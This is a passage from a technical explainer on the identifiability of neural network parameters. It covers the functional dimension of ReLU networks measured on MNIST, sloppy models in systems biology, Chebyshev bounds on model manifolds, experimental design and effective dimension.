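Parameter space therefore divides into regions, each with its own rank. The one-unit network on the inputs 0, 1 and 2 has six regions. The rank is 1 if the unit is off for all three inputs, 2 if it is on for all three, only for 0 or only for 2, and 3 if it is on for only two neighbouring inputs. Two batches with the same on/off pattern can differ in rank, because the inputs in one of them may lie on a line or share a black pixel.

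One can estimate the full functional dimension by drawing random inputs from a distribution that gives every region of the input space some probability. Let n* be the smallest number of inputs that can reach the full functional dimension, and p the probability of the least likely linear piece. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues show that n random inputs fail to reach this dimension with probability at most 4/(np), if n is at least 2n*/p. Some pieces of a deep network are so small that the bound would require an enormous sample, but in their experiments 20,000 to 40,000 inputs were often enough to reach the maximum.

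The number of linear pieces that contain data is itself a measure of complexity. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montufar, 2025) defines local complexity as the density of linear pieces over the input distribution and shows that it is lower in networks that learn low-dimensional features.

### How much is redundant over all inputs?

Because of the rescalings, the rank cannot exceed the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. Grigsby and colleagues proved that networks whose layers become narrower from input to output can attain this bound. Grillo and Montúfar extended this result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two. They proved it by showing that some open set of parameter settings is identifiable from the function on all inputs.

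Without the width condition, a network may be unable to reach the bound. A network with one input, one output and three hidden layers of one unit each has eight parameters and three hidden units, so the bound is 5. But each layer can only stretch, flip, shift or cut off what it receives, so the function has at most two kinks, with a flat piece on either side of a sloping one. The positions of the kinks and the heights of the flat pieces describe it completely, so the full functional dimension is at most 4.

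The theorem gives a maximum, and particular parameter settings can fall well below it. In an example by Grigsby and colleagues, a network with one input, two hidden units and a ReLU on its output has seven parameters. Its full functional dimension is 5 at some settings and 2 at others, where the output ReLU leaves only one kink and one slope. Removing superfluous units does not always remove the redundancy. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of settings at which no smaller subnetwork can compute the same function, yet the parameters can vary continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing it.

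In a network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 units and ten outputs, the rescalings account for only 90 of the 25,720 parameters. If the rank on the data is thousands below the parameter count, the cause must be either the inputs or the particular parameter values. Measuring the rank again at the same parameter values, but with inputs from all over the input space, helps to tell which. If the new rank is near the maximum, the cause is the inputs.

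### The rank on handwritten digits

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues made this comparison on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained networks of shape 784-w-w-w-10, with w between 1 and 85, on 6,000 images for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set). They computed the rank at the final parameters on the training images, on 20,000 test images and on 40,000 vectors of Gaussian noise.

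With noise as input, the rank was nearly always at or very close to its theoretical maximum of 2w² + 794w + 10, and with real images of digits it was lower. An earlier theorem by the same researchers shows that a network at the maximum is locally identifiable, so the noise inputs could determine these networks' parameters, up to rescaling, but the digit images could not.

Up to w = 25, the training and test images gave nearly the same rank, so more digits would probably not have raised it. This suggests that the shortfall comes from the distribution of digits rather than the sample size. In wider networks, the rank on the training images dropped below the rank on the test images. Both ranks also grew more and more slowly with width, while the maximum rank kept growing almost in proportion to width.

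Part of the difference between training and test images may come from sample size. With ten outputs, the 6,000 training images give 60,000 rows, so the rank on them cannot exceed 60,000, but the maximum exceeds that from w = 65 onwards. The test images give 200,000 rows, so the number of rows does not explain why their curve flattens.

Pixels that are black in every image explain another part of the gap. Each one lowers the highest possible rank by w, one for each first-layer unit. In MNIST's standard training set of 60,000 images, 67 pixels are always black.

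| Width w | Parameters | Maximum rank | Maximum with 67 black pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9,862 | 9,826 | 9,022 |
| 25 | 21,185 | 21,110 | 19,435 |
| 30 | 25,720 | 25,630 | 23,620 |
| 60 | 55,030 | 54,850 | 50,830 |
| 85 | 82,205 | 81,950 | 76,255 |

At w = 30, the black pixels remove 2,010 directions, or about 8% of the maximum. A sample of 6,000 images will have somewhat more black pixels than the full set, and each extra one would remove another 30 directions. But black pixels remove between 7% and 8% of the maximum at every width in the table, so they cannot explain why the ranks on real images flatten as the network gets wider.

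Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also followed one network with w = 30 through 3,000 epochs. The rank on noise fell about 3%, from the maximum of 25,630 to 24,769, so the parameters themselves became slightly more redundant. The rank on the training images fell throughout, even after epoch 120, by which point the network classified all of them correctly. The rank on the test images fell more slowly.

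In another experiment they added Gaussian noise to the pixels, clipped the values to between 0 and 1, and trained a new network at each noise level. Every network fitted its training images perfectly. As the noise increased, the rank on the training images rose nearly to the maximum, and the rank on the test images rose at lower noise levels. Even weak noise makes the border pixels vary, which in principle restores all the directions lost to black pixels. The rest of the increase could come from the more varied inputs or from the different trained parameters, because the experiment changed both.

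Randomizing the labels separates the effect of the parameters from that of the inputs, because the images stay the same. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues randomized the labels of up to 4,500 of the 6,000 training images. At w = 30, the ranks on training and test images rose between 0 and 500 random labels and then stayed roughly level. At w = 50 and w = 60, they rose more clearly, especially on the training images. The parameters must account for this increase.

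### Which directions have no effect?

Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, traced such directions to particular layers. They reduced each MNIST image to its 256 principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, so pixels that are black in every image do not affect the result. They trained their main network, which has three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, on all 60,000 training images. They then searched each layer for weight changes with no first-order effect on the outputs for 10,000 of those images.

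In networks that had learned the training set almost perfectly, such changes made up 16% to 64% of the parameter directions in the second and third hidden layers. Linear relations among a layer's inputs, the kind a black pixel creates, accounted for only 0% to 7% of the directions.

Many of the others came from units that are off for many images. A unit's incoming weights matter only on the images that turn it on. Suppose a unit has 128 incoming weights and a bias, and the vectors it receives on those images (with a 1 appended for the bias) span only 40 dimensions. Then 129 − 40 = 89 directions of change in its weights and bias have no effect, even if the vectors from all the images together span all 129 dimensions.

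Wider networks had more of this redundancy. After 500 epochs, the share of directions that had no effect in the second hidden layer was 6.7% at width 32 and 87.9% at width 256. At width 128, going from two to five hidden layers reduced this share from 79.9% to zero. The effect of width is consistent with the flattening curves of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, who varied the width but not the depth.

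The results on noise are harder to reconcile. When Lanzillotta and Hofmann replaced the digits with uniform pixel noise, 99.9% of the directions that had no effect in the second hidden layer still had none, as did 98.9% in the third. In the narrower networks of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, Gaussian noise made nearly every direction detectable. The experiments differ in width, loss function, preprocessing and type of noise. Uniform noise makes every image about the same shade of grey, so it may reach few linear pieces, while Gaussian noise includes negative pixel values that no image contains. The results from the narrower networks are good evidence that the inputs cause most of the shortfall there, but in the wider networks the trained parameters may cause much of it.

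### From rank to capacity

A network's rank also gives a lower bound on the variety of labelings that nearby parameter settings can produce. The fat-shattering dimension of a function class at margin γ is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every combination of outputs above and below some fixed thresholds, each by at least γ. The pseudodimension is the same count without a margin.

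Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that, for networks with one output, almost every θ and any ε > 0, the set of networks within distance ε of θ has a fat-shattering dimension, at some scale γ > 0, at least as large as the full functional dimension at θ. If the full functional dimension is r, there are r inputs whose Jacobian rows are linearly independent. By the inverse function theorem, small parameter changes can then raise or lower each of the r outputs independently. With the current outputs as thresholds, these changes can produce all 2^r combinations of above and below.

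In the one-unit network, small parameter changes can raise or lower the outputs at inputs 0, 1 and 2 in all eight combinations. But at inputs 1, 2 and 3, each nearby parameter setting gives outputs that lie on a straight line, so no small change can raise the middle output and lower the two outer ones.

The persistent pseudodimension at θ is the pseudodimension that remains in arbitrarily small neighbourhoods of θ. Since the argument works for every ε, the persistent pseudodimension is also at least as large as the full functional dimension. If all inputs must come from the support, the same argument gives a lower bound equal to the largest rank those inputs can reach.

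Guarantees about performance on new data usually require an upper bound on capacity, but these are lower bounds, so a low rank does not by itself imply a low capacity. The margin γ can also be extremely small.

### Limits of the rank

The computed rank depends on a cutoff below which a singular value (the strength of the Jacobian's effect in one direction) counts as zero. NumPy and PyTorch, which Bona-Pellissier and colleagues name as tools for computing the rank, set the default cutoff at the largest singular value times the longer side of the matrix times the machine precision. If the longer side is 60,000 rows, the cutoff is about 0.7% of the largest singular value in single precision and about a hundred-billionth of it in double precision. A direction with a thousandth of the strongest effect would therefore count toward the rank only in double precision.

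With smooth activation functions, the measured rank can depend on the cutoff. In networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found no parameter directions without effect at a relative cutoff of 10⁻⁹, but about as many as in ReLU networks at a looser cutoff. A rank also gives full weight to directions that the data barely constrain, as in the thin cloud around the line x1 = x2.

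The Jacobian describes only infinitesimal changes, but trained ReLU networks can often be moved much further along the directions it identifies as having no effect on the outputs. In networks of width 64, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found that families of straight-line changes that can be made to each layer independently accounted for about 94% of these directions, and rescalings for nearly all the rest. The parameters could typically move about 300 times as far along the straight-line families as in a random direction before the outputs changed noticeably.

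Nobody has proved a connection between these ranks and the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues list this as an open problem, and their measurements show no simple relation between the two. Rank and test error rose together with random labels. But when they widened the network from 12 to 85 units per layer, the ranks on real images rose while the test error fell from 10.1% to 5.8%.

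## Why do inputs from a narrow range leave most parameters poorly determined?

When inputs come from a narrow range, most parameters can be almost impossible to estimate even if the Jacobian has full rank. The eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix determine how precisely each direction in parameter space can be estimated. If a direction has eigenvalue λ per observation, its standard error after n observations is 1/√(nλ). A direction whose eigenvalue is a million times smaller therefore needs a million times as much data for the same precision.

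### Sloppy models in systems biology

Researchers first noticed such spectra in models of living cells. These models are systems of differential equations for protein concentrations, and most of their parameters are reaction rates that are hard to measure directly. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) describes the original case, Brown and colleagues' model of how a line of rat cells responds to growth factors. Brown's team fitted the model's 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. Afterwards, the 95% confidence interval of every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model predicted how the cells would behave under interventions precisely enough to be useful, and experiments confirmed some of these predictions.

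This is possible because, as Transtrum and colleagues explain, the predictions depend on the same stiff combinations of parameters as the data.

Gutenkunst and colleagues then examined 17 published models, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters. They used the logarithms of the parameters, so the eigenvalues measure sensitivity to relative changes. In all but one model, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between important and unimportant directions. A model with this kind of spectrum is called sloppy.

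In most of the models, many parameters had an uncertainty of more than 100% even when Gutenkunst and colleagues assumed that the model was exactly right and that there were 100 times as many measurements as parameters, with a 10% error in each measurement. Measuring the parameters one by one is not an easy alternative, because a single poorly known parameter can make the predictions inaccurate. Changing one parameter alone usually changes some stiff combination of parameters too.

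A sum of decaying exponentials is sloppy too, because changes in some decay rates can compensate for changes in others. Waterfall, Casey and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for one such model in *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*. It described the total radiation from twelve radioactive elements with unknown half-lives. Each eigenvalue was nearly ten times smaller than the one before, even though the model was correct and the data were complete. A mixture of fast and slow processes can add to the spread of eigenvalues but isn't needed to produce it. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021) note in *Information geometry of multiparameter models* that a complex biological network remains sloppy even if every rate constant is set to one.

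### A cubic polynomial on two ranges

A cubic polynomial shows how much the range of the inputs matters. Let

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x² + θ₃x³,

with x uniform on [−r, r] and noise of variance 1. The derivative with respect to θ_k is x^k, so the Fisher information per observation is the average of x^(j+k) over the inputs:

F_jk = r^(j+k)/(j + k + 1) if j + k is even, and 0 if it is odd.

The information on the k-th coefficient alone is r^(2k)/(2k + 1). Shrinking r from 1 to 0.1 doesn't change the information on the constant term, but it divides the information on the linear term by 100, on the quadratic term by 10,000 and on the cubic term by 1,000,000.

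The eigenvalues also reflect how changes in one coefficient can compensate for changes in another. Because the odd entries are zero, F splits into one 2 × 2 block for θ₀ and θ₂ and another for θ₁ and θ₃. A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with trace T and determinant D has eigenvalues (T ± √(T² − 4D))/2. For r = 1, the first block has T = 6/5 and D = 4/45, and the second has T = 10/21 and D = 4/525.

| Eigenvalue | r = 1 | r = 0.1 |
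|---|---|---|
| First | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.460 | 3.33 × 10⁻³ |
| Third | 0.0793 | 8.89 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fourth | 0.0166 | 2.29 × 10⁻⁸ |

The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue rises from 68 on the wide range to about 44 million on the narrow one. With 10,000 observations, the standard error of θ₃ rises from 0.066 to 66. A change in θ₁ can offset much of a change in θ₃, which leaves 16% of the information on θ₃, but this share is the same for every r, so compensation doesn't cause the difference in standard error.

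The fitted curve is equally accurate on both ranges. For any linear model with p parameters, the squared error of the fitted outputs, averaged over the input distribution, is about p/n when the noise variance is 1. The typical error here is therefore 0.02, whether r is 1 or 0.1. An error of 66 in the cubic coefficient has little effect on the output within the narrow range, because x³ is at most 0.001 there and the other coefficients offset part of the effect, but it matters for inputs outside the range.

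### The choice of parameters affects the eigenvalues

Rescaling the parameters removes the extra spread in the eigenvalues on the narrow range. If φ_k = r^k·θ_k, the model becomes φ₀ + φ₁(x/r) + φ₂(x/r)² + φ₃(x/r)³. Since x/r is uniform on [−1, 1], the eigenvalues are those in the first column of the table for any r.

Waterfall and colleagues give a more extreme example, with x between 0 and 1. The powers of x have similar shapes on this interval, flat near zero and steep near one, so changes in some coefficients can largely offset a change in another. For a cubic, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is about 15,500 times the smallest. The same polynomials can also be written as sums of Legendre polynomials, which are orthogonal on the interval. If the coefficients in these sums are the parameters, the Fisher matrix is the identity and the sloppiness disappears.

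Replacing θ with new parameters φ turns F into GᵀFG, where G is the matrix of derivatives of θ with respect to φ. Transtrum and colleagues point out that a linear change of parameters can turn F into any positive definite matrix without changing the model's predictions, so we can't conclude from a wide spread of eigenvalues alone that a model is effectively simple.

The original parameters often matter in their own right. Waterfall and colleagues observe that the scientific problem usually determines which parameters are of interest. A biochemist, for example, wants to know a reaction rate, not an arbitrary combination of rates. They also note that in nonlinear models, a change of parameters that removes the sloppiness is hard to find and may not even be single-valued. Taking logarithms of the parameters, as Gutenkunst and colleagues do, removes the dependence on units, but this does not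 work for neural networks, whose weights can be zero or negative.

*Causal Geometry* (Chvykov and Hoel, 2020) instead adds a second measure of distance between parameter settings, based on how precisely someone can set the parameters. A change of units affects both measures in the same way, so comparing them gives a result that does not depend on the units. The drawback is that the result now depends on what an experimenter can control.

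A more radical reply is to study the predictions instead of the parameters. The model manifold is the set of all lists of outputs (f_θ(x₁), …, f_θ(x_N)) that the model can produce on N given inputs. Relabelling the parameters doesn't change this set. One can measure its widths by following the straightest paths across it until they reach an edge. In sloppy models from many fields, these widths also shrink roughly geometrically from largest to smallest. In their 2021 review, Quinn and colleagues call such a set a hyperribbon because it is much longer than it is wide and much wider than it is thick.

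These widths distinguish a badly chosen unit from a parameter that has little effect. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, explain that if the unit is the only problem, a large enough change in the parameter will noticeably change the predictions. If the manifold is thin, some combination of parameters can go to infinity without a noticeable effect. For example, if the first measurement of a decay e^(−θt) is at t = 1, raising θ from 10 to infinity changes the outputs by less than 0.00005.

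The possible outputs of a polynomial with four unrestricted coefficients form a flat four-dimensional space without edges, so this manifold has widths only if something limits the coefficients. If their squares must sum to at most 1, the outputs form an ellipsoid whose half-widths, measured as root-mean-square changes in the output, are the square roots of the eigenvalues. These half-widths are 1.06, 0.68, 0.28 and 0.13 for r = 1, and 1.00, 0.058, 0.0030 and 0.00015 for r = 0.1. If differences below 0.01 are undetectable, the model has four effective parameters on the wide range and two on the narrow one. Renaming the coefficients does not change this count if the set of allowed functions stays the same.

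### Why smooth functions have thin manifolds

For smooth functions, a limit of this kind follows from the smoothness itself. Scale the inputs so that they lie in [−1, 1], and write the model's output as a Taylor series, Σ a_k(θ)·x^k. Suppose that for every allowed θ this series converges out to a distance R > 1 from zero, and that the function's size stays below c on the disc of radius R in the complex plane. A standard result, Cauchy's estimate, then gives

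|a_k(θ)| ≤ c·R^(−k).

*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound of this form to explain why a model can be sloppy even when its input is a single number.

1. Keep the first N terms of the series. Since |x| ≤ 1, the terms left out sum to at most c·R^(1−N)/(R − 1).
2. The truncated outputs at N inputs are Va, where a is the list of coefficients and V is the Vandermonde matrix, whose entry for input x_i and power k is x_i^k.
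3. Write a_k = R^(−k)·b_k. Each b_k is at most c in size, so the list b lies in a ball of radius c√N, and the outputs are VDb, where D is the diagonal matrix with entries R^(−k).
4. A matrix maps a ball to an ellipsoid whose half-widths are the radius of the ball times the matrix's singular values.
5. Setting all but the first m columns of VD to zero gives a matrix of rank at most m. The entries removed from column k are at most R^(−k), so the change has size at most √N·R^(1−m)/√(R² − 1). The (m + 1)-th singular value of VD cannot exceed this.

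The j-th full width of the ellipsoid is therefore at most

2cN·R^(2−j)/√(R² − 1) for j ≥ 2,

and the true outputs lie within the truncation error of the ellipsoid. Each bound is R times smaller than the one before. Quinn, Wilber and colleagues (2018), in *Chebyshev approximation and the global geometry of sloppy models*, derive the same bound from a theorem about eigenvalues, which Waterfall and colleagues had conjectured.

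R depends on the range of the inputs. If the original inputs fill [−r, r] and the series converges out to a distance S, scaling the inputs by 1/r gives R = S/r. With S = 2, shrinking r from 1 to 0.1 raises R from 2 to 20. The bound on the sixth width goes from 16 times smaller than the bound on the second to 160,000 times smaller.

At most about log(c/δ)/log R widths exceed a tolerance δ, apart from a factor that depends on the number of inputs. When c/δ = 1,000, this limit is about ten for R = 2 but only two or three for R = 20. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so adding a million more would not raise the limit as long as the functions remained equally smooth.

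Interpolation also shows this. Suppose that for every n, the n-th derivative of each allowed function is at most n! in size. If two such functions agree at n inputs, they differ at any other input x by at most twice the product of the distances from x to those inputs. If they agree at −0.9 and −0.5, they differ by at most 3.3 at x = 0.6. If they also agree at 0, 0.4 and 0.8, this bound falls to 0.08. Shrinking all the distances tenfold would divide the bound for n inputs by 10^n.

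### The Chebyshev bound

The Taylor argument makes a stronger assumption than necessary, because it requires the function to be smooth on a whole disc in the complex plane although the inputs lie on the real line. For example, 1/(1 + 4x²) is smooth at every real x, but its Taylor series about zero converges only for |x| < 0.5 because the function is infinite at x = ±0.5i. Quinn and colleagues avoid this problem by using Chebyshev polynomials, T_j(x) = cos(j·arccos x), instead of powers of x.

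Their condition involves an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1, whose two half-axes have lengths that sum to ρ > 1. If the function is analytic inside this ellipse and its size stays below M there, its j-th Chebyshev coefficient is at most 2M·ρ^(−j). The rest of the argument proceeds as before, and the j-th width of the manifold is at most

2M·√(4N² − 3N)·ρ^(2−j)/√(ρ² − 1) + 4M·ρ^(1−N)/(ρ − 1).

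The first term bounds the width of the ellipsoid, and the second accounts for the truncation. For 1/(1 + 4x²), ρ can take any value up to 1.62, so this bound applies even though the Taylor bound does not. If a function is analytic at every point within a distance R of the interval, ρ can approach R + √(R² + 1), which is about 4.24 for R = 2. The widths then shrink about twice as fast per step as the Taylor bound requires, though M can become very large as ρ approaches its limit.

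Quinn and colleagues tested the theory on three models that have little in common:

- a sum of eleven decaying exponentials with unknown amplitudes and decay rates;
- the speed of an enzyme reaction as a function of the substrate concentration, with four parameters;
- the number of infected people in a standard epidemic model, with unknown rates of infection and recovery.

Three models were each evaluated at eleven equally spaced inputs and required to have the same degree of smoothness, with R = 2. A single ellipsoid, computed from the singular values of the Vandermonde matrix, enclosed all three manifolds. Their successive widths shrank at close to the Chebyshev rate, with ρ about 3.81. At that rate, the tenth width is about 170,000 times smaller than the first.

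The bound also applies to a tanh network with one input and one hidden layer. If no incoming weight exceeds W in size, every point where the output becomes infinite is at least π/(2W) away from the real line. For W = 1, ρ can approach 3.4 if the inputs fill [−1, 1], and 31 if they fill [−0.1, 0.1]. If the outgoing weights are bounded too, such networks are nearly indistinguishable from low-degree polynomials on the narrow range, whatever their width. But for W = 100 and inputs in [−1, 1], the limit on ρ is only 1.016, so the bound is almost useless. The bound does not cover ReLU networks, which are not analytic, and narrowing the range simplifies them mainly by leaving kinks outside it.

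Smoothness restricts a model much less when it has many inputs, because there are more polynomials of each degree. Between the first and the tenth, the widths fall by up to nine powers of ρ with one input, while Quinn and colleagues' bound for two inputs falls by only three. With 784 inputs, there are 308,505 independent polynomials of degree two or less. Mao and colleagues argue that limited flexibility cannot explain the low-dimensional behaviour of deep networks, which can fit even random data. They attribute this behaviour instead to the inputs varying more in some directions than in others.

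### New experiments change the spectrum

More observations from the same input distribution raise every eigenvalue of the total information by the same factor, whereas observations at new inputs can raise the small eigenvalues much more. For the cubic with 10,000 inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the standard error of θ₃ is 66. Another 100 inputs from the same range reduce it to 65.8, while 100 inputs from [−1, 1] reduce it to 0.35.

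In *Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design*, Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) applied this idea to the growth-factor model with 48 parameters. They simulated experiments that combined different doses of two growth factors with changes that lowered or raised the activity of particular genes. They selected five experiments that together would determine every parameter to within 10%, out of about 164,000 candidates according to White and colleagues. Each of the five alone would leave some combinations of parameters undetermined, but these combinations differed between experiments.

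In *Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"*, Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011) replied that part of the improvement came from having many more effective data points. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto, 2014) reports that they also objected that the model was still sloppy after the new experiments and that the method required too much data. These objections concern the amount of data and the shape of the spectrum. They don't undermine the main point of Apgar and colleagues, that the choice of experiments largely determines how well one can estimate the parameters.

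Chis and colleagues tested how the choice of measurements affects the eigenvalues, separately from the number of measurements. They simulated 56 measurements of a chain of 14 chemical reactions with 16 unknown parameters. The eigenvalues spanned about 20 orders of magnitude when they measured only the first and last substances, but about six when they spread the measurements over all 14. In a model of ethanol production, where time is the input, 30 well-placed measurements gave a narrower range of eigenvalues than 60 evenly spaced ones, and better estimates of the two least certain parameters.

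They also showed that a sloppy model can have well-determined parameters. After they added designed experiments to the reaction chain, the model was still sloppy, but the average confidence interval was 4.7% and the widest was 10.5%. This is possible because sloppiness depends on the ratios between eigenvalues, while precision depends on their absolute size. For example, an experiment that halves every standard error improves the estimates but leaves the ratios unchanged. In a model of six interacting genes, the average confidence interval was 22.8% with the experiments that minimized sloppiness and 16.9% with those chosen to raise the smallest eigenvalue.

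All these calculations assume that the model is correct on the new inputs as well as the old ones. White and colleagues tested what happens when it is only approximately correct. They built a more detailed, 70-parameter version of the growth-factor model to stand in for the real system. They chose its parameters so that the original model's formula for each reaction should have been accurate to within 10%. They then simulated the five experiments with the detailed model and fitted the original model to the results.

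The fit failed. With about 7,000 data points, the sum of squared errors should have been about 7,000 in units of the noise variance, but it never fell below 96,000. Allowing for this misfit raised the parameter uncertainty from 10% to almost 40%, and the model lost its predictive power. Under the new conditions, about 60 parameter combinations of the detailed model had a noticeable effect, more than a model with 48 parameters could reproduce.

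White and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on how cells repair DNA after radiation. The model's estimated error was 0.76 times the measurement noise in the original 19 experiments, but 2.0 times the noise after they added 16 designed experiments. A wider range of inputs can determine parameters that a narrow range leaves poorly determined, but it can also expose errors in the model that had no visible effect before.

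### Learned terms in differential equations

In a differential equation, the path that the system takes determines which inputs the data contain. Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, study equations in which a small neural network replaces an unknown term and learns it from data. Their simplest example is a substance that promotes its own production and decays at a constant rate:

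dX/dt = A(X) − d·X.

The network learns the production function A, and the decay rate d is also unknown. Repeated fits matched the data equally well but gave very different production functions, and the data were compatible with a wide range of decay rates. This is because for any other decay rate d\*, the production function A\*(X) = A(X) + (d\* − d)·X yields the same equation.

Production cannot be negative, which rules out any decay rate d\* below d − A(X)/X. The network has to match A\* only over the range of X in the data, so a narrow range rules out fewer decay rates. Suppose A(X) = X²/(1 + X²), d = 0.4, and X rises from just above 0.5 towards 2. A(X) is at least 0.4X on this range, so a network that learns A(X) − 0.4X fits as well as the truth when combined with almost no decay. Data that extend to X = 3 would rule out decay rates below 0.1, and data that extend to X = 10 would rule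 out those below 0.30.

How well the parameters are determined also depends on which quantities are measured. In a second example, two substances promote each other's production. When Loman and Baker measured only one of them, the decay rate and the learned function remained uncertain, and the predictions for the other substance were wrong. When they measured both, they recovered the decay rate and the function accurately, even with noisier data. Much denser and more precise measurements of the first substance alone were also enough, so the function was identifiable in principle, but the original data were too weak to determine it in practice.

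## How does the spread of the inputs set the effective dimension?

The effective dimension condenses the Fisher eigenvalues into one number by counting each direction of parameter change as a fraction between 0 and 1:

N(α) = Σ λ_i / (λ_i + α).

A direction adds almost 1 to the effective dimension when its eigenvalue λ_i is far above the threshold α, one half when λ_i = α, and almost 0 when λ_i is far below α.

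### Where the formula comes from

Bayesian linear regression leads directly to this sum. Suppose the observations have noise variance σ², and the prior for each weight is a normal distribution around zero with variance s². Let λ_i be the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix, the average of xxᵀ over the n inputs. Along the i-th eigenvector, the data contribute a precision (one over the variance) of nλ_i/σ² and the prior contributes 1/s². The variance that remains is

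1/(nλ_i/σ² + 1/s²) = s²·α/(λ_i + α), where α = σ²/(n·s²).

The data remove a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + α) of the prior variance, and N(α) is the sum of these fractions. More observations or less noise lower α and raise N(α).

Ridge regression gives the same number without a prior. It minimizes the average squared error plus α times the sum of the squared weights. This penalty multiplies the i-th component of the ordinary least-squares estimate by λ_i/(λ_i + α). Statisticians call the sum of these factors the effective degrees of freedom.

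Maddox and colleagues trace effective dimension to Cleveland's 1979 work on fitting smooth curves. Gull used it in a Bayesian method for image reconstruction in 1989, and MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992 to count the directions in parameter space that the data had determined.

### The input spectrum in linear models

In a linear model, the derivative of the output with respect to the weights is the input x. The Fisher information per observation is therefore the input correlation matrix divided by σ², so for a given α, the effective dimension depends only on the inputs.

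The support limits the effective dimension N(α) in two ways. First, N(α) cannot exceed the dimension of the support's span, because that is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. Second, if every input lies within distance R of the origin, the eigenvalues sum to at most R², so N(α) is at most R²/α. For example, with 100 observations and σ = s = 1, the threshold α is 0.01. If the inputs stay within 0.1 of the origin, the effective dimension is at most 1, even if the model has a million weights.

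How far the count falls below these limits depends on how the inputs spread over directions. Suppose each eigenvalue is a fixed factor smaller than the one before:

λ_i = exp(−c(i − 1)).

An eigenvalue exceeds α when i − 1 is less than ln(1/α)/c. For α = 10⁻⁶, 14 eigenvalues exceed α when c = 1, and 139 do when c = 0.1. The smooth sum is very close to ln(1/α)/c + ½, which gives 14.3 and 138.7. The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula because the directions beyond the first few hundred contribute almost nothing in total.

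The table compares these spectra with one that falls more slowly, λ_i = 1/i², in the limit of many parameters. The third column shows the results with ten times as many observations, and the last column shows them with all the inputs divided by ten.

| Eigenvalues | α = 10⁻⁶ | Ten times the data | Inputs a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−(i − 1)) | 14.3 | 16.6 | 9.7 |
| exp(−0.1(i − 1)) | 138.7 | 161.7 | 92.6 |
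| 1/i² | 1,570 | 4,967 | 157 |

Ten times as much data adds a fixed number of directions, 2.3/c, with a geometric spectrum and multiplies the count by about three with the slower decay. A narrower range lowers the count in every row, but only if α stays the same. Rescaling the inputs and allowing proportionally larger weights restores the original count.

### From linear models to deep networks

For a neural network, Maddox and colleagues replace the input correlation matrix with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. For losses based on log-likelihood, the Hessian equals the Fisher information matrix when the fit is perfect. They compute only the largest eigenvalues, since the others hardly affect the effective dimension.

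A ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, was trained at increasing widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Once the networks were wide enough to reach almost zero training loss, widening them further lowered both the test loss and the effective dimension, even though the number of parameters rose. Wide but shallow networks had a high effective dimension and a high test loss.

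This comparison works only between models that fit the training data about equally well, because a network that gives the same answer to every input has a very low effective dimension but is useless. The effective dimension also depends on the choice of parameters, as the Fisher eigenvalues do, so Maddox and colleagues compare only models with the same parameterization.

Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022) found in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?* that the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix of typical image datasets drop sharply at first and then spread evenly over an exponentially large range. The Hessian and the Fisher information matrix of networks trained on these images had the same kind of spectrum. Mao's doctoral thesis, *The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (2025), which includes this work, shows this similarity for a 10-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.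 The network's hidden-layer activations also had such spectra.

A connection is plausible because the derivative of an output with respect to a weight is the product of the value entering the weight and the error signal coming back to it. Yang and colleagues follow both factors through the layers:

1. If the activation function's slope never exceeds a, a layer with weight matrix W multiplies the mean squared length of the values by at most a²‖W‖². Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.
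2. By the same argument, each layer multiplies the squared length of the error signal by at most a²‖W‖² on the way back.
3. The product of the two bounds limits the total Fisher information in each layer's weights. Adding up the layers gives, for m outputs and weight matrices W_0 to W_L,

tr F ≤ 2m·a^(2L)·tr(E[xxᵀ])·Π‖W_j‖²·Σ‖W_j‖⁻².

The trace (tr) is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues, so small inputs imply little total Fisher information. But the bound is loose. For a ReLU network with ten outputs and four weight matrices of norm 3, it allows the trace of F to be 58,320 times that of the input correlation matrix. Mao notes that the true trace at the end of training is usually far smaller, because confident predictions change little when the weights change slightly.

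The bound also limits only the sum of the eigenvalues, not their pattern. For the pattern within a single layer, Yang and colleagues show that if the eigenvalues of the values entering the layer fall quickly, so does a bound on the Fisher eigenvalues of its weights. This second bound repeats each eigenvalue once for every unit in the next layer, so in wide layers it falls much more slowly than the measured spectra. The argument also needs inputs with a steep spectrum to produce hidden values with a steep spectrum, which nobody has proved in general. The thesis gives arguments only for special cases, such as certain kernel models.

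A model's measured spectra don't always match the data's spectrum either. In a fully connected network on MNIST, the Hessian's eigenvalues fell at about the same rate as the data's, but the Fisher eigenvalues fell considerably faster.

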